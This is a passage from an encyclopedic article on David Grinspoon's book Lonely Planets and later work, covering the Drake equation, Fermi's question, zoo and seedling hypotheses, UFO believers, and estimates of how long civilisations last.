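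The next factor, ne, is less certain. Steve Bryson and colleagues used data from the Kepler space telescope to estimate that a Sun-like star has roughly 0.4 to 0.6 rocky planets at a distance where surface water could be liquid, though the margins of error are wide. The count also depends on what "suitable" means. Grinspoon would add some worlds without surface water and remove geologically dead ones.

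With fp at 1 and ne at 0.5, the ten in Mullen's calculation becomes 100. These two values are better known now, but the three biological and social fractions are as unknown as they were in 2003, and any of them could be tiny.

People often choose a middling guess for each uncertain factor in the Drake equation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that the calculation must instead include the full range of uncertainty. Suppose the other factors would give 1,000 civilisations if life always began on suitable planets, and someone thinks fl, the fraction of those planets where life begins, is equally likely to be 1 or one in a billion. The average is about 500 civilisations, yet there is about a 50 percent chance that there are none. With realistic uncertainties, the paper finds, it was never unlikely that humans would be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

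### Where is everybody?

Enrico Fermi asked his famous question in 1950, over lunch with other physicists at Los Alamos. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Where Is Everybody in Our Universe?* (2024), they had talked on the walk there about recent UFO sightings. Drake was struck to learn from *Lonely Planets* that someone had raised the same puzzle about half a century earlier.

The puzzle arises because the galaxy is old compared with the time it would take to cross it. It is about 100,000 light years wide, so a ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so even settlers who stopped for long periods at each star could spread everywhere in a small fraction of its age. One civilisation with the means and the wish to do so would be enough. Humans see no sign that this has happened. *A Critical Review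 on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) favours the term "Fermi problem", since a failed expectation is not a logical paradox.

The book's answers, as Kirkus Reviews summarises them, range from humans being alone to aliens already being here and secretly meeting selected people. Others are that aliens destroy themselves or don't care to colonise. The reviewer for *Tech Central Station* points out that a single exception would disprove either of these two. The answer that humans are alone avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how aliens behave.

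In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced aliens know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone, as people might leave a wildlife reserve. According to the *Tech Central Station* review, Grinspoon doubts that humans are interesting or important enough for this. He offers the seedling hypothesis as an alternative, in which Earth is one of many seedlings on a forest floor and galactic tourists would hardly glance at it. The SETI Institute describes a similar possibility, in which the galaxy is urbanised and humans live in a dull suburb.

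The seedling hypothesis has one clear advantage over the zoo hypothesis, which is that aliens who merely find Earth boring don't need to agree on anything. The zoo hypothesis needs every civilisation within reach of Earth to keep the same rule, and *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that the speed of light makes such coordination hard. News of the rule would take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

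The seedling hypothesis requires every alien to find humans boring. Most walkers ignore seedlings, but a botanist might spend years studying one, and a single alien with a similar interest in humans would undermine the explanation. Studying us needn't take much of an old civilisation's time either. Nielsen (2015) points out in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* that the 10,000 years of human civilisation would be 1 percent of the history of a million-year-old culture. The hypothesis also explains only why nobody has contacted us, not why astronomers see no alien engineering elsewhere.

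*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) agrees that it would be surprising for aliens to take so little interest in Earth, but warns that most ideas about them are "just figments of our psyches". *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* objects more sharply that people take explanations of this kind seriously because they would explain the silence, not because there is separate evidence for them. This objection applies equally to Grinspoon's seedlings and Ball's zoo.

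*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* also questions whether the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations. It compares how fast civilisations arise in places where they could live with how fast they die out. If they arise much faster than they disappear, they occupy nearly all of these places, and if they disappear much faster, nearly all are empty. A galaxy with enough civilisations for SETI to find, but not so many that we would already have noticed, needs the two rates to fall in a particular range, and there is no known reason why they should. The paper doesn't extend this pessimism to life in general, because a universe full of microbes would look much the same from Earth as one with almost none. Its argument therefore weakens Grinspoon's optimism about other civilisations more than his optimism about living planets.

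### How would an alien act?

SETI researchers assume that aliens would broadcast by radio, continuously, for thousands of years. Some UFO sceptics say that UFOs can't be alien spacecraft because aliens wouldn't behave like that. According to a review in *Science*, Grinspoon argues that both groups rely on preconceptions about alien behaviour, which nobody knows anything about.

Other sources support Grinspoon on SETI. Physics Today accepts the historian of technology George Basalla's point that technology on other planets may develop without radio telescopes. A reader commenting on The Daily Grail's *Lonely Planets, by David Grinspoon* asked why anyone would keep a radio beacon running for millennia, and noted that humans had already invented spread-spectrum radio, which scatters a message over many frequencies and is very hard to detect without the key.

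Some researchers have tried to assume less about how aliens behave. In an extract from *The Little Book of Aliens* published by The Colorado Sun (2023), the astrophysicist Adam Frank describes a shift from hoping for beacons to looking for technosignatures, the traces of a civilisation's everyday activity on its planet. This search could succeed even if aliens were not seeking our attention, but their activity would still have to be visible from Earth.

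SETI astronomers, however, use their assumption about aliens to decide where to point a telescope, much as space agencies use "life needs water" to decide where to send a probe. If the assumption is wrong, they will miss something. UFO sceptics use theirs to reject reports, which is harder to justify. They don't need it, though, because they can point out that the reports come with no good physical evidence and that people often misidentify planets, aircraft and balloons.

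The *Science* reviewer accuses Grinspoon of falling into his own trap, since he dismisses popular ideas about UFOs largely for being so "B-movie". The charge is right if Grinspoon means that real aliens would be more original. A better argument is that when witnesses describe aliens they have seen in films, the films can explain the descriptions, which requires no theory of alien behaviour. This argument also fits his history of people who imagined aliens in the fashions of their day.

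Andreadis found it "particularly distressing" that the book treats both SETI and UFO belief as matters of faith. She has a point about method, since the people who most wanted the Proxima Centauri signal to be real checked it and showed that it wasn't. Grinspoon has a stronger case about motives. Boutell reports his admission that the wish to believe in aliens is almost religious for many people, including scientists, and Friedman thought Grinspoon struggled to give a better reason for his own enthusiasm than "gut feeling".

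### Among the believers

Grinspoon had a family connection to UFO belief as well as to SETI. His father was a friend of John Mack, a Harvard psychiatrist who studied people who said aliens had abducted them. According to The Daily Grail, Grinspoon knew Mack as "Uncle John" and Sagan as "Uncle Carl". For the book, Grinspoon went to believers' meetings and travelled to the San Luis Valley in southern Colorado, which is known for strange sightings. The rancher Judy Messoline built a UFO watchtower there after her cattle business failed. She told the Los Angeles Times, in *Things Are Looking Up With UFO Watch Tower*, that she had opened it as a tourist trap, and thousands of people came.

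According to *Discover*'s reviewer, locals in the valley showed Grinspoon videos of UFOs and quoted their telepathic conversations with visitors. He also watched the skies of the Southwest, hoping to see a spacecraft, but saw none. He came away unconvinced that aliens were visiting, and Boutell says he names a few frauds. But he didn't think most witnesses were lying. He told Mullen that neighbours can look at the same sky and see different things, because belief can affect what a person sees.

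This explains how sincere people can report spacecraft that aren't there, and why he dislikes the way some sceptics treat them. In the book he complains of their "moralizing tone", and he describes extreme believers and debunkers as caught in a loop where "each side validates the other's existence". Harsh debunking makes science look closed-minded, which encourages believers to suspect a cover-up, which provokes more debunking. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) gives another reason for patience, arguing that scientists give "the quacks too much power" if they ignore the possibility of hidden visitors because ufologists like it.

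Grinspoon's patience is a weakness when he discusses cattle mutilations, in which ranchers find dead animals with organs apparently cut out. According to the *Tech Central Station* review, he sees no reason to blame aliens but considers some of the cases quite mysterious. Kenneth Rommel, a retired FBI agent who investigated such deaths in New Mexico, concluded in 1980 that scavengers were responsible in the cases he examined. Grinspoon asks whether it is "unfaithful to the church of Science" to admit that there are mysteries. It isn't, but a carcass may be unexplained only because nobody examined it soon enough.

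Drake wondered what a long section on UFOs was doing "in an otherwise scientifically sound book", and called it strange and even depressing. He had once looked into the subject and thought Grinspoon had reached the same conclusion he had, that it was important only to psychologists, psychiatrists and district attorneys. That makes Grinspoon sound more dismissive than he does in the passages other reviewers quote. Grinspoon rejected the idea that UFOs were alien spacecraft, but he thought scientists could learn something about how observation works from the people who reported seeing them.

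## How long civilisations last and what advanced intelligence would be

Grinspoon told Mullen that people often confuse L, the detectable lifetime in the Drake equation, with a forecast of how long humans will last. L is an average over all civilisations, so even a small fraction reaching what he called "cosmological lifetimes" would raise it enormously. Someone can therefore expect humanity and most other young civilisations to destroy themselves and still expect the galaxy to be full of old ones.

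### A few survivors can set the average

Grinspoon calls these survivors "immortals", and a chapter of *Lonely Planets* has the title "The Immortals". Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2017), in *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time*, summarise his idea as being that long-lived civilisations overcome every threat to their existence. They give his formula as

L = f_IC × T,

where f_IC is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become immortal and T is the time for which this has been going on.

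If b civilisations arise each year and a fraction f_IC of them never die, then after T years there are b × f_IC × T immortal civilisations. The Drake equation gives the number of civilisations as b × L, so L must equal f_IC × T. This formula leaves out the short-lived civilisations because they add so little to the total.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong the effect is. Suppose one civilisation arises in the galaxy every century, and 99 percent of them last 200 years while 1 percent last a billion. The average lifetime is

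0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 10 million years.

Dividing this lifetime by the century between births gives about 100,000 civilisations existing at once. Only two would be less than 200 years old, which supports Grinspoon's remark that humans are probably not typical.

| How long civilisations last | Average lifetime | Number existing at once |
|---|---|---|
| All last 200 years | 200 years | 2 |
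| 1 in 100 lasts a billion years, the rest 200 | about 10 million years | about 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion lasts a billion years, the rest 200 | about 201 years | 2 |

A small share of long-lived civilisations can account for most of the average lifetime, L, but in the last row their share is so small that they add just one year to it.

The calculation also assumes that civilisations have appeared at a steady rate for at least a billion years. If they had started to appear only ten million years ago, the 1 percent would so far have produced 1,000 survivors, not 100,000.

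Melloy describes Grinspoon's argument as a "logical, mathematical proof" that thousands of immortal civilisations exist in our galaxy. If one civilisation arose every century for ten billion years, one in 100,000 would have to become immortal to produce a thousand immortal civilisations. The arithmetic is sound, but it can't prove that they exist, because nobody knows whether the real fraction is higher, lower or zero. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu see no clear way to work it out from either theory or observation.

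The idea that a few very long lifetimes may drive the average is older than the book. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) traces it to Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan's *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) similarly warns that treating L as an average can lead to a "defeatist attitude" about searching, because a high average seems unlikely, even though a few long-lasting signals might be enough for a detection. Those signals could also outlast the civilisations that made them.

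Whether rare survivors dominate depends on how quickly lifetimes become rarer as they get longer. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) reports work that applied Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In that work, the number of signals with lifetime L is proportional to L^−α. If α is below 2, the longest-lived signals dominate the average, as Grinspoon supposed, but if it is above 2, the short-lived ones do. The work treats values of 2 or more as realistic and predicts that the first signal anyone detects will probably last less than a century. But it concerns signals that take a lot of energy to produce, which an old civilisation might not make.

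A constant risk of destruction would be worse for Grinspoon's argument. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models what happens when biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end a civilisation. If the risk stays the same from year to year, half the remaining civilisations die in each median lifetime, and after 80 median lifetimes about one in 10²⁴ is left. For one civilisation in a hundred to last a billion years, its yearly risk of destruction would have to be about one in 200 million. Grinspoon's immortals therefore have to find a way to bring the risk almost to zero and keep it there, since luck alone isn't enough.

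### What survival would take

According to the reviewer for *Science*, Grinspoon suggests in the last chapters that humans are not yet truly intelligent, and that becoming so will require much better collective behaviour. On this view, a species that was brilliant at engineering but destroyed itself would never have been truly intelligent. Grinspoon writes that his first question to an alien would be "How did you learn to live with yourselves?"

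Grinspoon doubted that humans would manage it, because they are so violent to one another. The *Science* reviewer found this too pessimistic. Grinspoon's examples of progress were SETI@home and world music, but the reviewer thought eradicating diseases and creating international courts for war criminals were better ones. Those examples are better, because both required governments to cooperate on something that mattered to them. Still, neither comes close to showing that humans could keep the risk of self-destruction low for a million years.

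Grinspoon also connects survival to his view that life is something that happens to a whole planet. He told Mullen that a biosphere can outlive its star only if it becomes sentient and comfortable with space travel. It must "wake up and consciously choose survival", which he thought Earth's was attempting through "the clumsy human experiment". Andreadis called the related image of humanity as the planet's brain a bad metaphor and worse science, "unless you think Gaia is a very disturbed personality". Her criticism is fair if he means the image literally, because a biosphere has no plans. But his practical point doesn't depend on the image, because when a star dies, anything still living on its planets dies too, and only a species with technology could arrange to leave.

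The book ends with speculation about immortal species and machine civilisations, which the *Science* reviewer considered even wilder than the rest. Kirkus Reviews mentions the related suggestion that our civilisation could be a stepping stone to a higher form of consciousness. Machines might escape ageing and disease but could still fight one another, so replacing biological bodies wouldn't by itself solve the problem of collective behaviour.

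### Would the survivors be kind?

Grinspoon is optimistic about more than survival. "The wise ones are out there waiting for us to join them," he writes. According to the *Tech Central Station* reviewer, he argues that advanced beings would have escaped self-destruction by developing compassion and environmental awareness. The reviewer objects that this disregards Grinspoon's own advice not to assume too much about aliens, and that their wisdom might include a strong defence and free-market economics.

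Grinspoon has a partial defence, because he argues from selection and not from a guess about alien psychology. Whatever else they are like, civilisations that tend to destroy themselves will mostly be gone after a million years. It is therefore reasonable to infer that most old civilisations lack this tendency, even though nobody has met one.

But it shows only that the survivors avoid destroying themselves. Compassion might achieve that, and so might a government that watched everyone closely enough to stop any attack. We also learn little from it about how survivors would treat outsiders, since a civilisation could live at peace with itself for a billion years and still harm its neighbours. Ants, for example, cooperate closely within a colony and kill ants from rival colonies.

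Andreadis adds that people can use technology sensitively only once they have enough of it to secure their survival. If so, compassion may be partly a result of security, and Grinspoon can't simply treat it as the cause.

In a later interview with Nola Taylor Tillman for Space.com, *'Earth in Human Hands'*, Grinspoon proposed that intelligence is the basic ability "to not wipe oneself out, to endure". By this definition every long-lived civilisation is intelligent, but not necessarily kind. The reviewer is therefore right about benevolence, but not about the simpler claim that old civilisations must be good at surviving.

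### From surviving to running a planet

After *Lonely Planets*, Grinspoon spent much of the next two decades on what a civilisation would have to do to last. In 2013, as the first holder of an astrobiology chair at the Library of Congress, he led a symposium in Washington on how long human civilisation might survive. Mullen (2013), in *The Longevity of Human Civilizations*, reports that the speakers included scientists, journalists and the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson. They repeatedly encountered the problem that no global "we" yet exists to make decisions. For example, environmentalists in North America want to protect wilderness, while those in Germany and India have other priorities.

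The speakers also disagreed about machines. The SETI astronomer Seth Shostak predicted that people would soon build one that could do what a brain does, even without fully understanding how. Robinson doubted that humans would ever merge with machines or download themselves into them, because nobody understands consciousness well enough. Grinspoon considered global warming the most imminent threat but didn't want less technology, saying "We can't go backwards."

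Grinspoon argues that a planet eventually becomes dangerous even if its inhabitants do no harm. In *How Long Will We Last?*, Grinspoon (2016) lists what humans must do to survive. In the next century they must stabilise their population and find energy and food supplies that don't wreck natural systems. Over the following centuries they need defences against asteroids and comets. Over tens of thousands of years they must learn to prevent ice ages, and in a few billion years they will have to shade the Earth, move it or leave, because the Sun is growing brighter. If they succeed for hundreds of millions of years, Grinspoon would call the result a new eon of Earth's history, the Sapiezoic, from words for "wise" and "life".

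Grinspoon finds some hope in prehistory. Most humans seem to have died around 75,000 years ago, probably in a volcanic winter, and he thinks the survivors' ancestors had learned to get through such disasters by using language to cooperate in new ways. This is weak evidence about the future, because we would not be here to consider it if our ancestors had died out, as the Neanderthals and other human species did. A volcanic winter is also an external threat, whereas much of what Grinspoon fears comes from people.

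In 2022 he worked with Adam Frank and the physicist Sara Walker on a more exact account of "planetary intelligence". They define it as gathering and using collective knowledge on a planetary scale, in a way that becomes part of how the planet works. They cite the worldwide response to ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of its beginnings. People noticed the damage, worked out its cause and changed their behaviour.

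The three distinguish four stages in a planet's development. A young biosphere has little effect on its planet, and a mature one helps to regulate it. A young technological society, such as ours, changes the planet unintentionally, and a mature one changes it deliberately to keep it stable. They rank present-day Earth below a mature biosphere in some respects, because human activity has made the planet worse at maintaining itself. This ties Grinspoon's criterion of collective behaviour to something measurable, but it doesn't show that any society has reached the last stage, or that a society at that stage would be compassionate.

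### Long lives in a quiet galaxy

If many civilisations last a very long time, it is harder to explain why nobody has seen them. *Fermi's Paradox* estimates that settling the whole galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years, so a civilisation that lived for a billion years could do it at least ten times over. Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, cites a 1981 calculation by William Newman and Sagan that civilisations with lifetimes of about 20 million years or more should be observable in our immediate neighbourhood. Grinspoon told Mullen in 2003 that if civilisations last for millions of years on average, "the galaxy should be noisy with signals".

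Centauri Dreams' *SETI in the Anthropocene* (2016) quotes *Earth in Human Hands*, where Grinspoon attacks what he calls the "inevitable expansion fallacy". This is the assumption behind the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Grinspoon thinks endless growth in a finite space ends in a crash, and that the species that last will probably all have given up the drive to expand. They might still travel in space, but without any urge to fill it.

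Jacob Haqq-Misra, who spoke at the 2013 symposium, had made a similar proposal with Seth Baum in 2009. Under their "Sustainability Solution", as Likavčan explains it, the silence may rule out only civilisations that keep growing exponentially. Slower-growing ones could exist without our having noticed them.

The word "all" is a weak point in Grinspoon's argument. If 100,000 long-lived civilisations exist, as in the earlier illustration, and only one in a thousand keeps expanding, then 100 do, and one could be enough to fill the galaxy. A reader commenting at Centauri Dreams doubted that even one advanced civilisation would follow a single principle for long, because it would split into groups that went different ways.

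Grinspoon could reply that expanding civilisations destroy themselves before they get far. That is plausible for growth on one planet, where resources run out, but settling other stars can be very slow. If each settled system founded one new colony every million years, the number of settled systems would double each time and could, on paper, reach 100 billion in 37 million years without any single system growing quickly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that whether expansion is rational depends on a civilisation's goals. One that wanted to preserve knowledge, reduce the risk of extinction or study rare living planets might have good reason to send out quiet probes.

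Grinspoon was more cautious in the Space.com interview, where he suggested only as an interesting possibility that advanced civilisations stop expanding, since "I don't think anybody can know anything about advanced aliens." He also suggested that very advanced technology might be hard to tell from nature. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which modelled several possible futures for human technology, also raises the possibility that most long-lived technological societies are difficult to distinguish from biospheres. Grinspoon still thought astronomers might recognise a planet whose inhabitants had deliberately stabilised its climate.

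However, this reply limits what his argument about averages can show. L measures how long a civilisation is detectable, not how long it exists. If old civilisations become almost invisible, they may be numerous and still add little to L. The galaxy could then be as full as Grinspoon believes, but radio searches would be much less likely to succeed than his remark to Mullen suggested.

### Recent attempts to limit L

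Some researchers have turned the argument round and used the silence to estimate how long civilisations can last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, get a limit of about 5,000 years. They rewrite the Drake equation as

N = N_EH × f × L / L_s.

N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the galaxy, which they take to be a million. L_s is how long a planet can support life, about five billion years. The fraction f of these planets that ever produce a technological civilisation is 1 in their most optimistic case. They assume the silence means that no more than one civilisation exists at a time, so N is at most 1. This gives L ≤ 5 billion years / 1 million, or 5,000 years.

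Rahvar and Rouhani stress that the result is an upper limit under those assumptions, not a prediction for humanity. It is very sensitive to f. Big Think (2026) notes that if only 1 percent of the planets produce a civilisation, the limit rises to 500,000 years, and if one in a million does, it rises to five billion. The number of planets matters just as much. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million plausible, which would put the limit at 50,000 years for the lowest number and 500 for the highest.

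The assumption that N is at most 1 is harder to defend. Radio searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so silence doesn't show that we are alone. Rahvar and Rouhani themselves say that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and about 100,000 years could coexist without detecting one another. They think the silence becomes really puzzling only for much longer lifetimes, because the light reaching us now left the galaxy's stars at different times over the last 100,000 years. But we see each star at only one moment in that period. If a civilisation 1,000 light years away broadcast for a few centuries and stopped 50,000 years ago, its signals passed Earth long before anyone could listen.

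If civilisations last less than 5,000 years on average, at most five in a million could last a billion years, as Grinspoon's immortals would. But he later came to think that old civilisations are common and hard to see, and a calculation that assumes they are absent can't test that view.

Michael Garrett, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), suggests a typical lifetime of under 200 years, on the hypothesis that AI destroys most civilisations before they can settle securely on more than one planet. Even if most civilisations do end that early, the average lifetime could still be millions of years, as in the illustration above, where 99 percent last only 200 years. Garrett's hypothesis therefore explains the silence only if nearly every civilisation fails and the machines also stop or stay at home, since *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry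 and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that a civilisation with self-running industry in space would probably send out at least a few probes.
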